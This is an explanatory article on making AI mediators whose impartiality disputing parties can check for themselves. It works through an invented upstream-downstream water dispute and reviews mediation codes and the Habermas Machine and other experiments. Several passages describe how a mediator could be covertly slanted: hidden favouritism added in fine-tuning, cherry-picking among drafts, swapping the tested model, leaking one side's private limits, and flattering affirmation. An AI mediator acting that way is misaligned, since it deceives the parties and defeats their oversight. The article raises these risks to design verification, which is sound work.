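# Designing AI mediators whose impartiality disputing parties can verify for themselves

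## What an AI mediator does and what impartiality means

An AI mediator is a computer system, now usually a large language model with supporting software, that helps opposed parties find terms or statements they can all accept. It may carry messages, summarise positions or draft a compromise, and the parties can refuse what it offers. A legal technology startup launched such a product at the American Bar Association's TECHSHOW in 2025, according to Nappi, in *AI Mediation*, and UMass Amherst (2026) has announced guidance from its dispute resolution centre on how mediators, arbitrators and judges should use AI. A party that suspects the mediator of working for the other side has little reason to use it, even if the developer meant well. Impartiality is verifiable when each party can check it using evidence that does not depend on trusting the other party, the developer who trained the model,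 or the operator who runs it during the dispute.

In an invented dispute, two communities, Karsa and Velm, share a river. Karsa, upstream, has 4,000 people, most of whom live from orchards, and controls the sluice and the gauge that records the flow. Velm, downstream, has 9,000 people and takes its drinking water from the river. A 1974 agreement, made when Velm was a third of its present size, gives Karsa 60 per cent of the dry-season flow. After two dry summers, Velm demands half, and Karsa publicly refuses to give up any of its share. Privately, Karsa would go down to 50 per cent if someone helped pay for drip irrigation, and Velm would settle for 45 per cent if Karsa guaranteed a minimum flow in August. The regional water ministry offers to run an AI mediator licensed from a private company. Velm distrusts the ministry because the minister grew up in Karsa, and Karsa distrusts the company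 because it already sells water meters to Velm.

### Mediation, arbitration and the four roles

The standard definitions of mediation rest on consent. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) describes a mediator as a third party who helps others, with their consent, to reach agreements they all accept. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005), the main American code, likewise describes an impartial third party who promotes voluntary decisions by the parties themselves. An arbitrator, by contrast, hears both sides and then issues a decision that binds them, usually because they agreed to that beforehand. Velm could therefore leave a mediation without agreeing to anything, but it would have to accept an arbitrator's decision even if it lost.

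Mediators' practice varies more than the definitions suggest. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. One of them stated the orthodox view: "The mediator's job is not to decide." Yet those who handled business disputes and small claims steered the parties more than those who handled divorces and workplace conflicts. An AI system can likewise do more or less of the mediation, and four roles are worth distinguishing because each gives it a different kind of influence.

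The lightest role is carrying messages. Human mediators do much of this in caucus, a private exchange between the mediator and one party, and 13 of the 21 interviewed described using it. Best (2026), in *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, a comment to the committee reviewing the American code, complains that caucus has become the default, with the mediator shuttling between rooms, filtering and relaying, so that the parties never hear each other in their own words. This leaves each side dependent on the mediator. If the mediator reports Karsa's "not without help for the farmers" as "no", Velm will bargain against a position that Karsa does not hold. The mediator also learns secrets, and the Model Standards forbid passing on anything from a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it. An AI mediator that has read both sides' confidences can break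 this rule without quoting anyone, by suggesting a figure suspiciously close to one side's limit.

A system that summarises a dispute helps define what the dispute is about. Opening with the 1974 agreement makes Velm look as if it wants to break a promise, while opening with Velm's growth makes Karsa look as if it is clinging to a privilege, and every sentence in both summaries can be accurate. Some systems also write a consensus statement, a text meant to win the agreement of people who disagree, and ask them to approve it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known example.

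When the system proposes terms, the parties' freedom to refuse protects them only against terms worse than no deal, and a biased mediator can favour one side without proposing such terms. Given the private limits above, both communities would sign any deal that includes the irrigation money and the August guarantee and gives Karsa between 50 and 55 per cent. A mediator that knows both limits can place its proposal at either end of that range. If it proposed 55 per cent for Karsa, Velm would accept the remaining 45 and never learn that it could have had 50.

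Judging gives an AI system the most influence over the outcome. The system might estimate who would win in court, score the two communities' claims, or pick the terms. If its choice binds the parties, the process is arbitration, even if it is called mediation. The Model Standards require a mediator to explain any additional role in the same matter and get the parties' consent before taking it on. A system also does some judging in its other roles, such as when it drafts thirty proposals and chooses two to show the parties.

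### Neutrality and impartiality

Mediators constantly use the words "neutrality" and "impartiality" but disagree on how they differ. The most useful distinction defines neutrality by the mediator's position, as having no stake in the dispute and no preference about how it ends, and impartiality by the mediator's conduct, as treating the parties equally.

The Model Standards require only impartiality by name, and define it as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator who cannot meet that standard must decline the case or withdraw from it. Mediators must also disclose conflicts of interest and should not accept a fee that depends on the result. The associations adopted the first version in 1994, and the 2005 revision is still current, though Exon and Watts (2026) report in *Mediation Standards of Conduct* that a joint committee is now assessing it. The United Nations separates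 impartiality from neutrality. Its mediators should run a balanced process and have no material interest in the outcome, but they need not be neutral, because they usually have a mandate to uphold certain universal principles. The UN also asks mediators to use an effective communications strategy to "seek to demonstrate" that they treat the parties fairly, which comes close to a demand for verifiability.

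Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, shows that a mediator can be impartial without being neutral. A tenant withholds rent because the landlord painted the flat white when the tenant had asked for dark blue. The mediator announces that the law gives the tenant no defence and turns to arranging a payment plan. This mediator is impartial, because any tenant in that position would hear the same thing, but not neutral, because the mediator decided in advance how the dispute should end. Stulberg thinks impartiality is therefore too weak a requirement, since a rule applied evenly may itself be unfair. In the river dispute, an AI mediator that treats the 1974 agreement as binding would be impartial in this sense, because it would say the same to any two communities with such an agreement, but Velm would always lose.

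Not everyone distinguishes neutrality from impartiality as Stulberg does. Douglas (2008), in *Neutrality in Mediation*, interviewed ten mediators at a community service in Brisbane, and some used "neutrality" simply to mean impartiality. They also tied it closely to the idea that the parties own both the dispute and its solution. In the literature Douglas reviews, mediators are neutral about the content and outcome of a dispute but not about the process, which they openly control.

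The distinction matters in practice for an AI mediator. A language model has no stake in the orchards, but the company that trained it and the ministry that runs it may have interests of their own, and it is hard to establish from outside whether the model itself has anything like a preference. The parties can, however, look for evidence of equal treatment in what the system writes. Impartiality in an AI mediator therefore means treating the parties alike in process and proposals, so that swapping their identities would change only what the facts require. The definition allows for factual differences because Karsa lies upstream, and swapping names does not change that. It does not resolve Stulberg's worry, which the parties can address only by agreeing on which rules and facts the mediator should treat as settled.

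### The objection that no mediator is neutral

Many scholars argue that mediators promise a neutrality they cannot deliver. Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. They looked for neutrality in the talk rather than in the mediator's character. In 24 of 30 cases, the second party to speak did little more than deny the first party's story. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker (2002), in *Disputing Neutrality*, explain how this happens. Whoever speaks first sets the moral frame, with themselves in the right. The mediator then organises the session around the issues raised in that first story, and the second speaker spends the time on defence. A well-meaning mediator with no stake in the dispute can cause this just by asking one party to begin. Cobb and Rifkin's count does not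 show whether second speakers also got worse terms.

Cobb and Rifkin also found that mediators use "neutrality" in two conflicting senses. One is impartiality. The other, as *Neutrality in Irish mediation, one concept, different meanings* recounts, is equidistance, which means keeping the parties in balance by alternately favouring each. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputed that equidistance is part of neutrality. Mayer (2012), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, argues more broadly that anything a mediator does, or refrains from doing, helps some parties more than others. For example, stopping a bully helps the person being bullied. Mayer adds that mediators who notice their own sympathy for one side may overcorrect and disadvantage that side.

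These arguments count against neutrality of effect, but much less against requiring equal treatment. Garcia and colleagues filmed a small-claims mediation about a CD player and a $250 loan that illustrates the difference. The mediator opened by asking the plaintiff, Sheila, "What's been going on?" but later offered the defendant, Doreen, "a chance to respond" and to tell what had happened "as she sees it". The mediator also remarked more than once on how stressful the dispute must be for Sheila, but never said the same of Doreen. Doreen complained of bias, and the session collapsed. Garcia and colleagues think the mediator may have been trying to help the party who seemed less able to cope, without telling either of them so. They do not believe perfect symmetry is possible or even desirable, but they identify the sentences that should have been different and suggest saying instead that it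 was now Doreen's turn to tell the mediator what happened.

Parties seem to care about this kind of symmetry. Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard (2019), in *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session*, surveyed parties and mediators from 35 real mediations and found that the parties' judgement of neutrality was more closely associated with equal treatment than with how well the mediator explained things. The sample was small, but neither speaking order nor talking time correlated significantly with whether the parties felt equally treated. A mediator could therefore seem fair to the parties while treating them measurably differently.

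### How a language model works and where a slant can enter

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each error, the developer slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the result as a next-word prediction machine. Pretraining can introduce a slant that nobody intended. If Karsa has had a newspaper for a century and Velm has not, the model will have been trained on more of Karsa's arguments, and on better-written ones.

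The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding the answers that human raters or another model prefer. The raters may prefer legalistic answers, which would help the party that holds the 1974 agreement. Someone with access could also add examples that teach the model to favour one party in certain circumstances without disclosing it.

After training, the operator steers the model with a prompt, which contains standing instructions followed by background documents and the parties' messages. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, but everything in it affects what the model writes. An instruction to treat existing agreements as settled would decide much of the water dispute before either community wrote anything. The choice of documents might do the same, and so might the order of the two submissions, which could recreate Cobb and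 Rifkin's first-speaker problem. Someone must also decide whose wishes prevail when they conflict. Garcia Ayala and colleagues list the lead mediator, any co-mediator, the parties, the host institution and the paying client, and argue that any ranking will go against at least one of them. In the water dispute, the ministry is both the host and the client, and it also writes the prompt.

The last step is sampling. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and the software draws one, so the same prompt can yield different texts. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the software more likely to draw the most probable word. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model has a 51 per cent chance of naming Karsa first and a 49 per cent chance of naming Velm first. At 0.1 Karsa comes first about 60 per cent of the time, and at zero it always does. A low temperature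 can therefore turn a slight preference into a consistent one.

Selecting among drafts after sampling can do more damage. Suppose an even-handed model writes a draft that strongly favours Karsa only one time in twenty. An operator who generates thirty drafts has a chance of 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent, of finding at least one such draft to present to the parties. The model did write that draft, and inspecting the model would reveal no fault.

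Tessler and colleagues observe that language models can handle almost any input because they aren't bound by fixed rules, but that this also makes them opaque and unpredictable, which can undermine the legitimacy of their output. Nappi goes further and concludes that using a model as a mediator violates the duty of neutrality because models have biases. Nappi grants that human mediators have biases too. The reply that parties can report and sanction a human overlooks a test that software allows. Anyone can restart a language model from the same state as often as they like and give it the same case with the names exchanged, whereas a human mediator would remember the first hearing.

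### The verification problem

Even if the ministry's mediator is impartial, Karsa and Velm do not know that it is. Each has to be convinced separately, since what reassures one may alarm the other. If engineers from Karsa examine the system and say it is fair, Velm learns little, because Karsa would be just as pleased with a system rigged in its favour. The developer wants a sale and chose the questions in its own published tests. The operator can edit a log, or run an honest test on one model and use another in the mediation. All three may be telling the truth, but an outside party cannot distinguish honest evidence from doctored evidence.

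By Bayes' rule, Velm should multiply its odds that the mediator is fair by the ratio of the chance of seeing the evidence if the mediator is fair to the chance of seeing it if the mediator is rigged. If an audit passes 95 per cent of fair systems and 10 per cent of rigged ones, a pass should move Velm from even odds to 9.5 to 1. But if the ministry controls the report and would publish a pass 95 per cent of the time whether the mediator is fair or rigged, the ratio is 1, and even a long report should leave Velm's odds unchanged.

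Simply assuring the parties of impartiality works no better. When Doreen complained, the mediator insisted on not taking sides, but Garcia and colleagues note that this was unconvincing because the mediator offered no evidence. Evidence would also protect an honest mediator because, as Mayer notes, people unhappy with an outcome easily conclude that the process was unfair.

Before they can rely on the system, Karsa and Velm need answers to five questions:

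1. What counts as impartial? The two communities have to agree on which differences between them justify different treatment. Velm's larger population may be a reason for more water or an irrelevance, and no test can settle that for them.
2. What does the procedure let the mediator influence? A system that only relays approved messages can do less harm than one that hears both sides' secrets and then names a figure.
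3. How was the model made, and how does it behave? This takes in its training data, its fine-tuning and its conduct when somebody tests it on disputes like this one.
4. Who can change it? A new prompt, a different temperature or a routine update from the company can undo whatever the parties established beforehand.
5. Is the system that the parties tested the one now running? Velm's experts may spend a month on a model and find it fair, and the ministry could still connect the negotiating table to another.

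## What experiments with AI mediators have found

Several teams have tested AI mediators on people, mostly to learn whether the systems help them agree. In the best-known study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The system ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than today's, so its scores are out of date. Its procedure still matters because most later work either borrows from it or criticizes it.

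### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions average 65 words. The members never talk to one another. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 statements that the whole group might accept. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and the software counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning statement.

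The machine repeats this process to produce several winners. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) gives the number as four and examines whether so few samples are enough when the number of possible statements is practically infinite. The members then rank the winners themselves, and the software counts their rankings by the same rule. Next, each member privately criticises the top-ranked statement. The machine drafts new candidates from the opinions, that statement and the critiques, and the members rank them. Finally, the members choose between the original top-ranked statement and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

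The designers fine-tuned the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the ranking model on earlier participants' rankings. The ranking model gives each statement a score *r* for each person. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of modelling choices between pairs, turns two scores into a probability:

P(the person prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

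Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead means about 73 per cent. In a 2026 essay on the machine, Tessler and colleagues attribute the groups' high approval of the statements mostly to the simulated election.

### A vote with three people and three statements

The software counts rankings with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements head to head. Suppose the machine has drafted three statements for a small group from Karsa and Velm:

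- A: Karsa should keep its 60 per cent because the 1974 agreement says so.
- B: Karsa should give up some water if it gets help paying for drip irrigation.
- C: Velm should get half the water now because it has more people.

| Group member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard owner from Karsa | A | B | C |
| Engineer from Karsa | B | A | C |
| Parent from Velm | C | B | A |

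Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie, but B wins when the options are compared in pairs. It beats A by two to one because the engineer and the parent prefer it, and beats C by two to one because the owner and the engineer prefer it.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that out of seven people, three rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method resolves this circle by comparing chains of victories, rating each chain by the winner's votes in its weakest victory. The chain from A to C through B rates 5, and C's direct victory over A rates only 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and so wins overall, because A beats B with 5 votes and the only chain from B to A includes C's 4-vote victory. With only three people, a circle of this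 kind leaves all three statements tied and requires a separate tie-break.

The designers also wanted a rule that kept near-copies from splitting the vote, because a language model asked for 16 statements may well write the same one several times.

The accuracy of the simulated count depends on the accuracy of the predicted rankings. If the ranking model wrongly predicted that the engineer preferred A to B, A would beat both of the others by two to one and the group would never see B. The engineer would not notice the mistake, because the machine does not show people the rankings it predicts for them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that future versions could display the predictions and let people correct them.

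### What happened in the British groups

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues assembled 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The researchers trained them to write group statements and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings, but the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement when the researchers adjusted for length.

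The comparison left out the critique round, so it compared one machine draft with one draft by a trained amateur. The task did not allow much of what a professional mediator does, such as asking a party why August matters so much or noticing that two people have misunderstood each other. The 56 to 44 result is therefore weak evidence of how the machine would do against a professional.

The researchers also showed the statements to 155 outside raters, who found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The abstract reports greater "perceived fairness" for the machine, but the detailed results are more mixed, because the raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. A party worried about impartiality would care more about those two ratings than about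 clarity.

The groups' critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, between 64 and 68 per cent of final choices went to the revised statement. People may like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran 50 more groups in which the machine wrote some of the revisions without seeing the critiques. These groups ranked revisions higher when the machine had used their critiques.

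Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. After deliberation the score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Scores did not change in another 75 groups that read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, so reading the other side's views does not by itself explain the rise. The rise may not be due to the AI, however, because in an exploratory analysis groups converged about as much in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

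The researchers then measured whose views the statements reflected. They used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and placed each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, almost exactly their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Among the participants themselves, however, the majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 per cent. The weights are rough, since an opinion's place on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with the position its writer reported.

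Weighting every person equally is also only one way to treat the parties equally. If everyone in Karsa and Velm wrote an opinion, Velm would supply 69 per cent of them, and a machine that gave each opinion the same weight would lean towards Velm. Karsa would probably expect the two communities to have equal weight.

Finally, the researchers ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners, for instance, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not move. The researchers checked whether a political slant in the statements could have caused these shifts and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring, though a test on this scale could miss a small effect. The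 researchers were also looking for a lean towards "agree" or "disagree" across many groups, whereas Velm worries that the mediator will favour Karsa in one particular negotiation.

### Experiments on disputes between two parties

The British participants had opinions on public questions but no quarrel with one another. Hale and Gratch (2026) studied something closer to an ordinary dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They must settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, or walk away.

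Human participants played the 164 sellers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer. Fifty-nine sellers had no mediator, 50 had a novice human mediator recruited online, and 55 had an AI mediator. In the AI condition, a small version of GPT-5 read each message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the full GPT-5 wrote to the parties. Both the human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

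Each side had 100 points divided among the issues according to its priorities. Its score was the sum of each issue's points multiplied by how fully it got its way on that issue, from 0 to 1. The buyer put 57 points on the refund, 16 on removing the seller's review, 14 on keeping its own review and 13 on an apology. A hypothetical seller might put 70 points on removing the buyer's review and 10 on each of the other issues. If the buyer gets a full refund, both reviews come down and nobody apologises, the buyer scores 57 + 16 = 73 and the seller scores 70, for a joint score of 143. If the seller had instead put 70 points on avoiding a refund and 10 on removing the buyer's review, the same deal would have given the seller only 10.

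Hale and Gratch measured this room for trade as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' points, which is near 0 when both want the same things and higher when their priorities differ. It is about 0.59 for the first invented seller and 0.01 for the second. In disputes with more room for trade, AI-mediated pairs tended to reach higher joint scores than human-mediated pairs, but the effect was marginal (p = 0.056). This may be because the AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities and the novices at 7 per cent.

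The clearer result was that sellers' negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly with human mediators, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. But another language model, GPT-4.1, produced the emotion scores, and their correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The measure of negative emotion combined all three.

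Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. Disputes ended in a walkout 47 per cent of the time with the AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with none, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Hale and Gratch acknowledge that results from a human arguing with a machine may not carry over to two humans, and that high-stakes use would require a comparison with trained mediators.

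An earlier study by Hale, Kim and colleagues, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, had a similar result. They showed 106 observers part of a recorded dispute with two possible interventions, one by GPT-4 and one by a novice, without revealing which was which. GPT-4's intervention was chosen by 71 observers and the novice's by 35. The observers had no stake in the disputes, and the recorded parties never got to react to either intervention.

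Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party before the sides meet. They asked 38 students to imagine a quarrel with two roommates over chores, guests and noise. Twenty prepared with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with human mediators. Bergen and Kraus call these mediators professional but don't report their number or experience. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. The AI also estimated the students' priorities more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the humans.

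However, 36.6 per cent of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Students who had prepared with the AI ended up caring slightly more about the disputed issues, while those who had talked to a human cared less. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and tested it on 22 more students. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent, but this time the rise in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was not statistically significant. With so few students, the two versions may not differ in how much trust they earn. Still, a mediator that privately agrees with Karsa and then with Velm could win the trust of both communities, and neither should take that trust as evidence of impartiality.

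Evidence from professional mediators and real disputes is much thinner. Researchers at York University and the University of Sydney have registered *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, which is due to end in March 2027. They were prompted by evidence that informal mediation can disadvantage weaker parties. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds test scenarios from real conflicts in eight domains and varies factors such as the parties' cultural identity and emotional reactivity. Its automated scoring agrees fairly well with human experts (0.82), but no real party has to live with the results. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders have used AI to look for shared statements, in dialogues that are mainly relevant to how opponents can share control.

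Companies already offer AI mediators for real cases. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes Dyspute.ai's Adri, which works only from the case file and is instructed to disregard any demographic information it picks up. This account comes from the company, and a party would need test results to know whether the model follows its instructions.

### What approval leaves undetected

The experiments measured whether people approved of a text, thought it fair, trusted the mediator, calmed down or moved closer together. A biased mediator could do well on all of these. A mediator that always proposed giving Karsa 55 per cent of the water, the most Velm would accept, could get as many signatures as one that proposed 52.5 per cent. Joint scores have the same weakness, because moving a point from one party to the other leaves the total unchanged.

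The experiments also did not test whether a party could check the system. Tessler and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance and published their questions and the participants' feedback, so outsiders can recheck the statistics. But the participants could not confirm which model had written the statement they saw, or that the software had picked it by the advertised rule. That hardly mattered in a study with nothing at stake. It would matter more in the river dispute, because the water ministry would run the software and Velm already distrusts the ministry.

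None of these studies included an operator who wanted one side to win, although such an operator could interfere with the drafting, the predicted rankings or the count. A direct test would be to pay someone to bias the mediator towards one party and see whether the other party notices. The parties might also cheat. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people state their opinions sincerely, and that some may learn to manipulate it after repeated use. People discussing the voting age have little reason to bluff, but Karsa has a strong reason to write that it will never accept less than 60 per cent.

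### The objection that consensus is not deliberation

Critics from political theory doubt that the Habermas Machine should maximise agreement. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people shut in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the machine. Sætra sees deliberation as a social process in which people come to understand and respect one another, often through the friction that the machine removes. The British experiments did not measure whether participants gained respect for people they disagreed with. Sætra also worries that people who see the AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

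Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design confines participation to a private space and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. Participants did not choose the questions either. A language model generated them, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. The designers named the machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who they say proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under idealised conditions. But according to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas does not hold that deliberation should be structured to reach consensus. Zaghouani concludes that approval is not enough and that people must also be able to trace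 how a statement used their words and contest it. One proposed check is to delete a person's contribution, generate the statement again and see what changes.

The designers, Tessler and colleagues, have answered some of these criticisms. They reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing every opinion in it. They concede that private mediation loses body language and the chance to build relationships, and they want any real use to be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. In the 2026 essay, they add that privacy frees people from social pressure, and that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise or reject. Most participants in the British experiments felt that they had influenced the outcome, and very few felt pushed towards a view.

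The objection is strongest when discussion is the main purpose, as in a citizens' assembly. Karsa and Velm mainly want acceptable terms, and an agreement reached without any joint meetings could still supply both with water. But they will have to run that agreement together for years, and the experiments offer no evidence on whether people who have dealt only with a machine can do that.

Aiming for approval can also make the terms worse. Tessler and colleagues warn that it might produce short, bland statements in large groups. Both communities might approve a promise of "adequate" water for Velm in August, then disagree in the first dry summer about what "adequate" means.

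## Why opponents distrust mediators and what proof can change

A party's approval or disapproval of a mediator cannot show whether the mediator is impartial. Psychologists have found that people in a conflict tend to discount the other side's proposals and to see hostility in accounts of the dispute that outsiders consider balanced. So Karsa and Velm could both feel cheated by a mediator that treated them exactly alike.

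### Discounting an offer because of who made it

Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger developed the idea around 1990. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a survey that asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Among people told that President Reagan had proposed the plan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

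The plan lost only ten points when it was attributed to the analysts instead of Reagan, which is a good reason to let a third party make proposals. Velm might reject a 52.5 per cent share for Karsa if Karsa suggested it, but might consider the same figure from a mediator. That advantage disappears if Velm believes the ministry's mediator speaks for Karsa. Some of Velm's caution is reasonable, since Karsa knows its own interests and is unlikely to propose a clause that hurts them. But the same caution can also lead Velm to reject a deal it would have welcomed from anyone else.

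*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same tendency in an ongoing conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by the Israeli government lower if the researchers said it was Palestinian. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. A third study examined whether the supposed author also affected how people interpreted the terms.

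The other side's reaction to an offer can also affect how people judge it. In *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction to a Concession*, Israeli Jews' opinion of a concession that Israel had proposed to the Palestinians depended on whether the report they read said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. A mediator could therefore change Karsa's answer by first telling Karsa how Velm had answered.

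Ross was also one of Maoz's co-authors. There appears to be no preregistered replication of reactive devaluation (one whose researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data). The effect has appeared in quite different conflicts, but its typical size is uncertain.

### When both sides see bias in the same report

The hostile media effect concerns accounts of a dispute rather than offers to settle it. In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. The students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour). The 68 pro-Israeli students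 gave it an average rating of 2.9, and the 27 pro-Arab students 6.7.

Vallone and colleagues found two reasons for the gap. First, the students disagreed about what they had just watched. Pro-Arab students thought that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 per cent. Second, they disagreed about what fair coverage would have looked like. People who think one side is entirely right will object to a report that treats both sides as partly right. The disagreement about fairness remained when the researchers adjusted for what each student believed the programmes had contained.

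Proof can help much more with the first problem than the second. If Velm complains that the mediator's summary mentions the 1974 agreement six times and Velm's population once, anyone can check by counting. But if Velm believes the agreement is obsolete and deserves no mention, an accurate count will not satisfy it. The communities would have to agree beforehand on what a fair summary should include.

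The effect is real but less dependable than the Beirut study suggests. In the same team's survey of 160 voters before the 1980 American election, 66 per cent thought the media had been fair, although 89 per cent of those who saw a bias thought it ran against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed people specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but by then few participants felt strongly about the candidates.

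*The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a preregistered meta-analysis, combined 46 results from 23 experiments. On average, opposing groups' ratings of a report's hostility differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average member of one group sees the report as more hostile than about 75 per cent of the other group does. The Beirut study had the largest gap, at 2.24, and a few results showed a gap in the opposite direction. Krismer found no sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. Later studies found smaller effects, though the Beirut study must account for part of that trend, because the next oldest study in the analysis dates from 2001.

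The research gives little support to mediators who take complaints from both sides as a sign that they got the balance right. Suppose a score of 5 means a fair summary, 9 means one that strongly favours Karsa, and each community sees any summary as two points more hostile to itself than it really is. A summary that scores 6 leans towards Karsa, but Karsa will read it as a 4 and complain, while Velm will read it as an 8 and complain more loudly. No one established that the Beirut coverage was balanced, either. The students who supported neither side rated it 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' rating, although the better-informed among them fell about midway between the two camps.

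### Whether people expect a machine to be fairer

An AI mediator might escape some of this suspicion if people think of machines as impartial. Many do, but they may still want a human to handle their case. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human manager made the choice and one where an AI did. Participants rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI), and the average was 4.18. Yet 76.7 per cent wanted the human to decide. One said the machine "doesn't take into account my charm", and participants generally thought they would have a better chance of getting the job with the human.

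In a second experiment, 369 people chose between a biased human and an impartial AI for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans. 63 per cent chose the human when the human was biased in their favour, but only 19 per cent did when the human was biased against them. When they knew the human was biased but not in which direction, 63 per cent chose the AI. People seem to want impartiality most when they fear the alternative will hurt them. If the ministry offered a choice between a mediator from Karsa and an AI, Velm would probably choose the AI and Karsa might not.

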